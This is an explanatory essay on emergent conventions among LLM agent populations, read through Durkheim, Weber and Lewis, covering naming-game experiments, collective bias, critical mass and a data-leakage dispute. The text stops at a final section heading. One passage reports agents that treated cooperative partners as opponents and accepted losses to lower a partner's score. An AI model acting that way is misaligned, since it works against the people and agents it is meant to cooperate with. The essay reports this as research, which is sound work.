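# Social norms among interacting AI agents: social facts or regularities

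## Norms, regularities and social facts

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group, such as how to greet someone or what to wear to a funeral. Sociologists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what kind of thing these rules are. The same question now arises about groups of AI agents, because agents that interact repeatedly can develop shared behaviors that nobody programmed.

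Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up populations of 24 agents, all running on the same large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points; if they differed, each lost 50. Matches were rare at first, but after enough meetings every agent named the same letter every time. This happened with all four models the researchers tried. Any of the ten letters would have worked, and different runs ended on different ones.

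An LLM agent is a language model run so that it acts repeatedly in an environment, usually with some memory of what has happened. Here the memory was a few lines of text. Before each choice, the researchers gave the model the rules, its own and its partners' last five choices, and the points it had won or lost. They asked it to predict a player's next move and used the prediction as the move. The text did not mention a population, so no agent had been told of a group it might conform to.

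A set of agents that act on one another in this way is a multi-agent system. Engineers built such systems long before language models, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) recounts that norms in the older ones were explicit, machine-readable rules, which anyone could look up. LLM agents rarely have such rules. In the letter game, nobody picked the letter and no rule prescribes it, yet an agent that gives a different one loses points. What kind of thing is the shared usage?

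### Durkheim's social facts

The classic candidate is Émile Durkheim's "social fact". In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895; English translation 1982), Durkheim wanted to show that sociology had a subject matter of its own. Everyone eats, sleeps and reasons, and if all of that counted as social, sociology would have nothing to study that biology and psychology did not already cover. In the first chapter, *What is a Social Fact?* (1982), he therefore reserves the term for ways of acting, thinking and feeling that are external to individuals and constrain them.

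Externality means that a way of acting exists outside any one member of the group. Durkheim gave the example of his own duties as a brother, a husband and a citizen, which were defined by law and custom and which he had learned through education. He noted that people often have to consult the legal code to find out what their obligations are. The language he spoke and the money he used to pay his debts also functioned independently of his use of them.

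Constraint becomes apparent when somebody resists it. If a person breaks the law, officials prevent the act, undo it or punish it. If a person ignores the customs of dress, others laugh and keep their distance, which Durkheim considered a milder form of constraint. In some cases nobody needs to react. Nobody forces a Frenchman to speak French to his compatriots or to pay in legal currency, but any attempt to do otherwise will fail. An industrialist is free to use the previous century's methods, but he will go bankrupt if he does.

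A thought that everybody happens to have is not social for that reason. Durkheim held that a social fact is general, or spread throughout the group, because it is collective, by which he meant "more or less obligatory". Being general does not make it collective. His closing definition has two versions. In the first, a social fact is a way of acting "capable of exerting over the individual an external constraint". In the second, it is a way of acting that is general throughout a society while having "an existence of its own, independent of its individual manifestations". He thought the two were equivalent, since a pattern that exists outside individuals could become general only by constraining them.

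The shared letter meets these criteria fairly well. No agent chose it for the group, and an agent that departs from it loses 50 points when the match fails. This loss resembles the Frenchman's difficulty more than a legal penalty, because no agent imposes it as a punishment and the partner loses 50 points too. The agents produced the usage themselves, but Durkheim allowed that members can help make the social facts that bind them.

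Constraint is harder to establish than this suggests. Critics of the first edition objected that a physical environment also constrains people. Durkheim replied that social pressure comes from "the prestige with which certain representations are endowed", whereas physical pressure comes from the rigidity of matter. In the letter game, the researchers fixed the penalty. An agent that repeats a letter because its record shows that the letter earned points may be responding to something like prestige or to something more like a physical barrier. Its choices would look the same in both cases.

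Durkheim's first rule of method was to consider social facts as things. He used "thing" to mean whatever the mind cannot come to know through introspection and has to study by observation and experiment. He argued that people understand their own motives poorly, and the motives of others who share in an institution even less. The rule is advice on how to study social facts, and Durkheim rejected many readers' interpretation of it as a claim that society is a kind of substance. It suits LLM agents rather well, because a researcher can count the letters the agents output without first deciding whether they mean anything by them.

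### Weber's starting point

Unlike Durkheim, his German contemporary Max Weber started from the individual. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber says that sociology seeks to understand social action and thereby explain its course and effects. He defines action as behaviour to which a person attaches a subjective meaning, and it is social when, because of that meaning, it takes account of what others do. For this purpose, states, firms and families are only the results of what individual people do. A state exists only to the extent that people are likely to act in certain ways with it in mind. The view that social phenomena must be explained through the actions and attitudes of individuals is now called methodological individualism.

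Weber's examples show how much this leaves out. When a shower begins and everyone in the street opens an umbrella, their action is not social, because they are all reacting to the rain. A collision between two cyclists is close to a natural event, but their attempts to avoid each other, and the insults or blows afterwards, are social action. Accepting money is also social, because the person who takes it expects many strangers to accept it later.

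LLM agents fit this scheme awkwardly. Each agent's output depends on what earlier partners chose, unlike the actions of the people with umbrellas. But for Weber, causal influence alone does not make an action social. Someone who picks up a useful procedure by watching another person is influenced by that person without orienting the meaning of the action to them, whereas someone who copies a procedure because it is fashionable does orient it to others. To classify the agents, an observer would have to know whether they have anything equivalent to "subjective meaning". Weber admitted that the border is indefinite even for human beings, who mostly act out of habit and half-consciously.

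Weber thought machines could be understood only through the purposes people had in making and using them. On this view, all the meaning in the letter game would lie with the three researchers, and the agents' agreement would be a statistic like rainfall or death rates, which have causes but no meaning of their own. He was less strict about animals, and could imagine a sociology of the relations between people and animals to the extent that animals understand commands or anger. He knew of no machine that answered in sentences, and his remarks do not settle whether to treat one like other machines or like animals.

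The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) describes Durkheim as the usual representative of holism, the view that social entities are in some sense fundamental. Durkheim offered his criteria as outward signs for locating social facts. A reader who sides with Weber, and rejects Durkheim's further argument that society is irreducible to its members, can still use them for that purpose.

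### Regularity, convention, norm, institution

Weber also compares a salesman who visits certain customers on fixed days with a civil servant who arrives at the office at a fixed hour. An observer who recorded only their movements would find the same sort of pattern in both. The salesman keeps to his days out of habit or because it pays, and he can stop when he likes. The civil servant is subject to rules, would suffer for breaking them, and would usually also feel that he had failed in a duty.

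A regularity is a pattern of behaviour that recurs across a population, whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem when another solution would have worked as well. Shaking hands where another society bows is a human example, and the agents' letter is an especially pure case. According to the philosopher Rescorla (2024), the central task is to explain how conventions differ from "mere regularities".

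A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group treat as required or fitting. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, imagines a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and take offence when one of them turns up without it. Accounts differ on whether a norm requires attitudes, sanctions or both. A sanction is any reaction from others that encourages or discourages a behaviour. An institution, in the narrower common sense of the word, also has roles and formal rules. A legal system, for instance, has judges and officials whose job is to enforce the law, whereas any member of the club can show disapproval of a missing bandanna. Durkheim used "institution" more broadly, for every belief and way of behaving that a group has established.

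Tooth brushing is a regularity without a norm in this sense. A norm can also exist without a matching regularity. As an example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik people. Starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch, and they avoided accepting gifts. An observer would have seen little sharing, yet the hunters' evasions make sense only if a norm of reciprocity was still in force.

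Writers on AI agents use these words loosely. Ashery and colleagues define conventions as unwritten, arbitrary and collectively shared patterns, and count moral judgements among their examples. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes the same experiments using "social conventions" in one sentence and "emergent norms" in another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "interaction norms" for those that develop through repeated local interactions between agents that adapt to each other, and the letter would probably qualify simply because it developed this way. By the stricter definition the letter is a convention, and nothing in the game shows that it is also a norm, because the agents could only output a letter and had no way to object to a partner's choice.

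### Two senses of "objective"

Durkheim called his duties objective because "it is not I who have prescribed these duties". In this sense, a thing is objective if it does not depend on what any one member of a group intends. In a stricter sense, a thing is objective only if it would exist whatever anybody thought. Money is objective only in the first sense. Shops will still accept banknotes if a single shopper loses faith in them, but if everyone lost faith at once, the notes would no longer work as money.

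Bicchieri illustrates the contrast with a story about the last person on earth, who comes across a broken chair. The chair will stay in its corner until it rots, whether or not anyone thinks about it, but the norm of telling the truth has already gone because nobody is left to believe in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Searle holds that social reality is ontologically subjective, because it exists only through people's attitudes, while claims about it are epistemically objective, because they can be right or wrong. Some philosophers conclude that Searle is an anti-realist about the social world. Others answer that a thing may depend on minds and still be real. Critical realists, for example, argue that social entities are real because they have causal powers.

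Whether the agents' usage is objective even in the weaker sense depends on the model. Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always gave a rival name. In one model's populations, these dissenters had to make up as much as 67 per cent of the group before the rest switched. In populations of 48 using another model, one dissenter, or 2 per cent, was enough to overturn the weaker of two names. A usage that one member can overturn is hardly independent of that member. Durkheim might have replied that even successful innovators meet opposition, and that this opposition reveals the constraint.

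In the stronger sense, the letter is closer to the banknote than to the chair, because if the researchers erased all 24 memories, the agents would return to where they were in the first round. But a banknote depends on beliefs, and these memories hold lines of text. If LLM agents have no beliefs, then the use of the letter, unlike chairs or money, depends on what every agent has stored but not on anyone's attitudes.

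"Social fact or regularity?" is therefore several questions, which can have different answers for the same pattern. For the letter, the findings so far are that members act alike because of one another and that a member loses something by deviating. Whether the pattern survives one member's deviation depends on the model, and whether anyone treats the deviation as wrong is not yet known. Counting letters cannot by itself settle the further question of whether the group pattern is something over and above the members.

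The two labels do not exclude each other either. A regularity is a pattern that recurs, whatever its cause. A norm that people mostly follow is therefore also a regularity, with a measurable frequency and causes that can be investigated. Durkheim relied on this when he used rates of marriage, birth and suicide to isolate social facts from individual circumstances. Weber counted statistical uniformities as sociological generalisations whenever they expressed an understandable meaning. Neither saw a conflict between being social and being open to causal explanation.

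### The "artificial social fact"

In *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (September 2026), M. Şahin Bülbül proposed the term "artificial social fact" for a collective pattern that emerges from repeated interactions among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any single agent, and can then shape the behaviour of other agents. The essay reports no new experiment, and its main evidence is the work of Ashery and colleagues.

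Bülbül cautions that it "may be premature" to call such a pattern a social fact in Durkheim's own sense. An agent may write "I trust you" or negotiate with another agent, but Bülbül argues that it would be a scientific mistake to assume that this behaviour reflects human consciousness, intention or experience. Bülbül also thinks it is unsound, at this stage, to conclude that AI systems have a society. Bülbül proposes studying measurable patterns without reference to minds, and regards this restraint as a methodological advantage.

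The letter easily qualifies as an artificial social fact under Bülbül's definition, but so do many other patterns. For example, delivery robots that keep blocking one another in a corridor produce a pattern that no single robot's behaviour explains and that changes what each robot does next. Durkheim made the much stronger claim that a social fact cannot be reduced to the members even when they are all taken together. He also required that it constrain them, whereas Bülbül requires only influence. Bülbül's essay does describe a more demanding case, in which new members adopt the behaviour and it persists whatever any single agent prefers, but the definition does not include adoption by new members. The letter game does not test this condition, because the newcomers that Ashery and colleagues introduced were scripted to dissent and could not learn the local usage.

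Researchers can apply this broad definition to any population of agents without taking a position on what the agents think or feel. It excludes cases like people opening umbrellas in the rain, where nobody interacts, but it groups conventions with traffic jams. To tell which of these patterns are norms, researchers would have to look at how the other agents respond when one of them departs from the pattern.

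## How agents that meet in pairs settle on one convention

The letter game is an example of a problem that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people then rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, neither heard from the other. It did not matter who rang back, as long as the other person waited. Residents developed the practice of having the original caller ring back, though no one had made it a rule.

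### Lewis's definition

Lewis's definition applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The regularity is a convention if, in almost every instance of the situation:

1. almost everyone conforms to it;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
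4. almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, given that almost everyone does;
5. almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to some rival regularity, given that almost everyone conformed to that one instead.

Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge in the population. Everyone has reason to believe it, everyone has reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it, and so on. Some public fact, such as years of calls in which the caller rang back, gives everyone these reasons at once, and Lewis did not think people run through the series in their heads.

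Once the agents in the letter game converge, they conform to the convention, and any of the other nine letters could have served instead. The clauses about preferences depend on whether points can stand in for preferences. If they can, the two players' preferences coincide exactly, because both gain points or both lose them. But Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to lower the partner's score.

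Expectations are harder to establish. An agent's choice does track what its partners have named, which is roughly what we would see if it had expectations about them. But the prompt describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2" and no wider group. Lewis might have accepted this, since he allowed that someone could expect conformity from each person they deal with, one at a time, without thinking about everyone at once.

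The agents can't have the common knowledge that Lewis required for a convention, because each agent's record shows its meetings with several different agents as a history with one partner. An agent that inferred that its partner remembered the same rounds would be wrong about most of them. Some philosophers think this requirement is too strict for people as well, and without it the agents come fairly close to what Lewis described.

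### The naming game

Convergence itself needs almost none of this. The naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995, produces a shared word among agents that have no preferences or expectations at all. In the minimal version, which Ashery and colleagues used as their theoretical baseline, every agent keeps a list of words, empty at the start. A program then repeats these steps:

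1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer.
2. The speaker sends a word chosen at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it.

At first the agents invent many words and their lists grow. As the lists begin to overlap, more meetings succeed, and after each success both agents delete every other word from their lists. A word on many lists succeeds more often, so it gradually replaces the others until it is the only one left. In a group where anyone can meet anyone, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as the population size to the power 3/2, so a group four times as large takes about eight times as many meetings.

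De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used a language model in the third step. They gave the model the hearer's list and the new word and asked whether to add the word. If the model answered yes, the program cut both lists down to that word. The model can make two kinds of error. It can answer no to a word the hearer already has, so that a success goes unrecorded, or yes to an unfamiliar word, so that the hearer replaces its whole list with that word.

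De Nobili and colleagues ran groups of 150 agents on three small models and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. With Llama 3.1 8B, agents at higher temperatures accepted more unfamiliar words and took longer to agree. Mistral 7B made few errors at any temperature. Phi-3 often failed to accept words the hearer already had, and at the lowest temperature its agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 meetings. The researchers state in their abstract that groups always reach consensus, but this result is an exception. The prompt is also a little odd because it covers only adding a word, yet when the model answers yes, the program deletes the others.

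### Choosing a letter

In Ashery and colleagues' game, both agents name a letter at the same moment, with neither acting as speaker or hearer, and then each learns what the other named. The prompt includes no instructions on how the model should use its record. What would a player who simply wanted the most points do?

Suppose the chance that the partner names a given letter is p. Naming that letter earns 100 points with probability p and loses 50 with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is

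100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

An agent whose last five partners named Q three times and M twice can estimate p as 0.6 for Q and 0.4 for M. Without referring to the group, it can then calculate that Q is worth 150 × 0.6 − 50 = 40 points and M is worth 10. It should therefore name Q, which adds another Q to its next partner's record and makes that partner slightly more likely to choose Q later.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, tested whether agents behave like this. They compared the formula, which is based on expectations, with a rule that favours whichever letter has earned the agent the most points per use. The two rules often agree, but they differ after a failure. If an agent says Q and its partner says M, the agent learns from its own payoff only that Q did badly, so it has no reason to prefer M to the eight other letters. An agent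 that expects partners to repeat themselves should say M next. The expectation rule explained the agents' choices better at every memory length they tested.

Ashery and colleagues' data fit the formula where it gives a clear answer. They recorded how Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M after each likely history of two meetings. When both partners had named the same letter, the model named it at least 98.9 per cent of the time. When the partners had named one letter each, the formula values both letters at 25 points, but the model still favoured M. After saying M and hearing Q, then saying Q and hearing M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, although the two figures would match if it treated the letters alike.

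### Collective bias

Small asymmetries of this kind add up to collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' separate preferences predict. To measure it, Ashery and colleagues asked agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M, and the choices split almost evenly for all four models. They then ran the game with groups of agents, 40 times per model. Every group running on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did 36 of the 40 running on Llama 2.

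The count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 26 out of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence of collective bias in that model for this pair of letters. Some biases also exist in individual agents before they interact. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, and individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had met anyone.

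With ten letters to choose from, agents running on three of the four models quickly settled on a shared letter, within 15 rounds (a round is as many meetings as there are agents), or about 30 meetings per agent. Agents running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents running on Llama 3 also converged. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are several generations old, so current systems may not share their particular leanings.

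*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to much larger groups. Running a language model for every choice made by 10,000 agents would cost too much, so the researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory. Simulated agents then chose words according to those probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups running on the live models. The study used eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

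In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. Sometimes it amplified them, so that groups settled on a mildly favoured word far more often than agents' first choices would suggest. In other cases it created a bias where agents had started out neutral, or reversed the preference. Llama agents individually leaned towards "straight" over "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The ordinary naming game produces only amplification, even with a built-in preference for one word.

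It is hard to predict from individual agents which convention a group will settle on. All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", yet groups running on QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were also more predictable. Above some size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in groups of up to about 10,000. A few combinations of model and word pair did not converge, such as large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young".

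### Why large groups become predictable

To explain this, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in a preprint under the same title, described an infinitely large population with one equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here k is one possible memory, meaning a record of an agent's recent meetings. With two words and up to five meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. x_k is the share of agents that hold memory k, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that share changes.

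The term −x_k covers agents that leave the state of holding memory k. A new meeting adds a line to an agent's record and, once the record is full, removes the oldest line, so the agent no longer holds that memory. The number of agents that leave the state rises with the number in it.

The double sum, taken over all pairs i and j, gives the total inflow of agents into memory state k. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, x_i x_j is the probability that an agent with memory i meets an agent with memory j. P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent has memory k after this meeting. It depends on which words the two agents are likely to say given their memories, and the language model enters the equation only through this term. An agent whose memory is already full of one word, and which says and hears that word again, is counted as both leaving and re-entering the same state,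 so its contributions to the outflow and inflow cancel.

Suppose, as a made-up example with much simpler agents, that each agent remembers only the last letter it heard and repeats it. The share that remembers Q after a meeting is the share that says Q, which is x_Q. The equation becomes dx_Q/dt = −x_Q + x_Q = 0, so any mixture of Q and M stays as it is. Now suppose that agents remembering Q say M by mistake 1 per cent of the time, while agents remembering M never say Q. Then dx_Q/dt = −x_Q + 0.99x_Q = −0.01x_Q, and Q dies out. In a group of 24, chance could hide this slight bias towards M for some time, but in an infinite group chance averages out.

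The real agents have longer memories, but the reasoning is similar. Every simulation starts with empty memories. The equation has no randomness, so the same start always leads to the same end. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point, meaning that a population exactly there would stay there. For most pairs of words, either only the favoured word's fixed point is stable and small deviations from the other grow, or both are stable and the path from empty memories leads to the favoured one. For "less" and "more" in Llama groups, neither is stable, and large groups remain mixed.

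### Overturning a convention

Critical mass is the share of committed dissenters needed to overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with the same letter, either M or Q, before adding dissenters. In three of the four models, the critical mass depended on which letter the agents started with.

| Model | Agents | Dissenters needed to overturn M | Dissenters needed to overturn Q |
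|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means the Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any dissenters. Switching the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents took the same number of dissenters in either direction, which fits their weak preference between the letters. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the researchers ran that test only three times.

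In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues ran experiments with people that put the critical mass between 21 and 25 per cent. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve open-weight models with that range, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The set-up again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five meetings. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven, and none fell within the human range. It was 20 per cent for two models and 30 or 40 per cent for the other five. In two more models, the largest group of dissenters tested, 40 per cent, failed to overturn the convention.

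The estimates of 20 per cent miss the human result only slightly. One agent in a group of 24 is about 4 per cent of the group, and each estimate is only the smallest tested share that succeeded in at least half the runs. The higher estimates are better evidence that the agents differ from people. The benchmark did not include larger or newer models, so it is unknown whether they would come closer to the human result.

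The models that converged did so at least twice as fast as the classical naming game. Many agents favoured the same name from the start, which adds to the suspicion that they are reproducing something from their training.

### Networks and memory

In all the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. But deployed agents usually have a limited set of contacts, and designers can choose how much each agent remembers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, where each agent could meet only three others, and set the agents' memory to two, five or ten meetings. Four of the networks connected agents fairly evenly, and the other four contained clusters of agents that mostly met one another.

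When agents had a long memory, the clustered networks settled sooner than the even ones, after about 190 meetings compared with 615, but often on a different letter in each neighbourhood. With a memory of two, the even networks were faster, at 419 meetings compared with 926. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, probably because agents kept records of partners who had since switched. Agents that linked two clusters had the most trouble, since their partners in different clusters kept using different letters.

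Lewis defines a convention relative to a population, so if each cluster keeps its own letter, every cluster has a convention but the 16 agents as a whole have none. Most meetings still succeed, so an observer who looked only at the success rate could easily miss this.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had stored to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Sparse networks, with four contacts per agent, took up to twelve times as long to agree as groups where everyone could meet. The network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always converged, the same word won most runs in every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". Large groups always settled on "she" when everyone could meet,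 and on "he" in the largest sparse networks.

Agents could also reach agreement when their contacts were fixed. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in the large well-mixed groups, but they always did when each had the same four neighbours throughout. When the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, agreement disappeared. Small pockets of agreement seem to last only if the same agents meet repeatedly.

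The position of dissenters mattered even more than the shape of the network. In the most uneven network, a few hubs had many contacts while most agents had few. The median critical mass there was 3 per cent when dissenters occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they were among the least connected agents. A single figure for how firmly a group holds to a convention can therefore be misleading. For most of the models, conventions were also harder to overturn in groups where anyone could meet anyone than in networks with randomly placed dissenters, but the reverse was true for Llama agents defending their favoured word.

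### Agreement without a reward

All of these coordination games reward agents for matching, except the version by De Nobili and colleagues, whose prompt mentioned no points. Öz (August 2026) reported in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that much larger groups agreed without any reward. The study behind the report is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026.

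Each of these agents started with one of two meaningless options. Instead of pairing agents, the program picked one at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others, and prompted it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not instructed to agree or to follow the majority. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

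De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula described nearly all the models. Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is then

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent is tossing a coin.

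Suppose 60 per cent of a group chooses A, so that m = 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent picks A with a probability of about 77 per cent, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55 per cent, below the current 60, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. When β is only slightly higher, the group drifts towards an uneven split and keeps fluctuating around it. Quick and complete agreement requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

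For most models, β also fell as the group grew, although the models could still count the options in longer lists about as well. The two trends together limit group size, and the researchers estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for groups of 1,000 is limited. In the preprint, De Marzo and colleagues timed a single GPT-4 Turbo run at that size, and they inferred from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β that it could coordinate in a group that large.

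Most of the pairwise simulations showed no such limit, and groups of 100,000 could still agree. One likely reason is that an agent in a pairwise game works from five lines of memory however large the group is, while De Marzo's agents read a list that grows with every new member. Flint and colleagues also regard the two settings as distinct, because only De Marzo's agents can see the whole group.

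Agreement without a reward is also further from Lewis's idea of a convention. An agent in the letter game gains something when its partner conforms. The agents in De Marzo's groups follow the majority even though nothing depends on whether the others agree. Without such a gain, they have no coordination problem to solve and no payoff that could stand in for a preference that others conform. According to Öz, De Marzo regards this kind of agreement as only "a basic ingredient", and does not take the study as proof that agents can cooperate on complicated work.

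Lewis thought that conventions among people are usually norms as well. Someone who breaks one acts against what others want and have good reason to expect, and those others are likely to think worse of that person for it. This argument depends on people's expectations and preferences, which convergence does not reveal. The experiments show that agents can coordinate without a plan, and even without a reward, but not that any agent is obliged to go along.

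## Whether the shared pattern comes from interaction or from training

Copies of one language model share the same training, so when they agree, the agreement may come from that training rather than from their interaction. In that case, the agreement would be widespread but not social in Durkheim's sense.

The comparison with clocks fits the version of the letter game with the whole alphabet, where agents favoured A from their first choices, but not the version with only Q and M, where agents that had not yet interacted did not agree. But training may still explain how the agents reacted to one another once play began.

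### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the letter game. The first is about a rule in the experiment's code that, as in the classical naming game, deletes all words except the matched one from memory after a match. They argued that this rule makes convergence trivial, because the matched word is then more likely to come up again.

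Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the letter game, defended the rule in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* as a standard part of the naming game. They added that the puzzle is how the many pairs that at first agree on different words end up with the same one.

The experiments suggest more directly that the first objection fails. Ashery and colleagues report that the prompt listed all the letters in every round, so an agent could always have picked another. In its second meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent still repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if the letter had just succeeded, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had just failed. Flint and colleagues' later simulations have no deletion rule, and nearly all of those groups converge too.

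The second objection is data leakage, which happens when a model's training data include the material researchers later test it on. Research on coordination games is easy to find, so the agents might be repeating outcomes described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg argue that an observer could not tell such repetition apart from agents developing their own convention.

The researchers tested what 14 models knew about the game by giving each one a description of it and asking ten times whether it resembled an existing theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the researchers checked the scores by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They were less good at predicting that everyone would converge on a single choice, though many did. These answers show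 what models can recall when asked, which may differ from what they use while playing.

Newer models seem to recognise an experiment's aim more often. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations that use LLM agents, had six recent models read the instructions from 576 studies and guess the aim. They were right 65.2 per cent of the time. Older models were right 50.8 per cent of the time in a pilot review of 39 papers, although the two sets of studies differ.

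A model can identify an experiment without being able to report its result. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of LLM agents in simulated asset markets, OpenAI's o3 mentioned previous experiments when it explained its price forecasts. But when the researchers asked several models how high the price bubble had risen, none came close to the correct figure of about 1,000, and most guesses were nearer to 100 to 300.

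### What the reply establishes

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether the letter game involved a single opponent or a whole population, and every answer was a single opponent. Most research on the naming game involves large populations, so the models do not seem to have been drawing on it. GPT-4.1's statement to Barrie and Törnberg that the game would converge "globally" described how two players would reach agreement.

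GPT-4.1's advice would also have been bad for a group. It said that rational players would stick with their first successful choice. If all 24 agents did this, different pairs would stick with different letters and the group would never agree.

The habits that Llama 3.1 agents showed in their second meeting would not be enough to produce agreement either. Suppose every agent always repeats a success and, after a failure, switches to its partner's letter. When an agent that says Q meets one that says M, each adopts the other's letter, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement must therefore depend on how agents respond to longer and more mixed records, which Barrie and Törnberg did not ask about.

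The reply also cites the experiments with committed dissenters, who could not have changed the outcome if the agents were following a script towards a fixed letter. This rules out a fixed script, but an agent that had learned from its training data to match its recent partners would also give way to dissenters. The size of the critical mass is better evidence. Experiments with people had put it at about a quarter of the group, so models reproducing this research should have come close to that figure, but the results ranged from zero to 67 per cent.

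The zero came from Llama 3.1 groups, which abandoned Q for M without any dissenters. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a population spontaneously losing its consensus, but they had created that consensus by filling every memory with Q, and no Llama 3.1 group had settled on Q in 40 ordinary runs. The switch shows that agents were not just following the standard advice to stick with a convention. It also shows how strongly this model favours M once play begins, a tendency that presumably comes from training.

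Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage could spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. When they tried the game informally in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

The strong version of the leakage objection fails because nothing the models could recall about coordination games would have told them which letter to use or how a group of 24 would come to agree on it. A weaker version still holds, because training probably taught the agents to repeat choices that had worked and to match their partners, and they would not have reached agreement without some such tendency.

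A comparison in the original study supports this. Ashery and colleagues examined the base version of Llama 3.1, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests. After a success, the base model repeated the name only about 58 per cent of the time on average, and after a failure it switched about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers ran the comparison to see whether tuning causes collective bias, and concluded that they could not attribute the bias to tuning. The figures also suggest that tuning produced much of the tendency to repeat a successful name. The comparison is imperfect, since the base model chose between random strings instead of letters.

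Both training and interaction affect the outcome of the letter game. In small groups, training shapes how agents respond, and the history of their meetings helps determine which letter wins. In very large groups, the same word wins every time, so the model determines the outcome, but only through interaction. An agent's first choice may even be the other word.

### Comparing copies that talk with copies that do not

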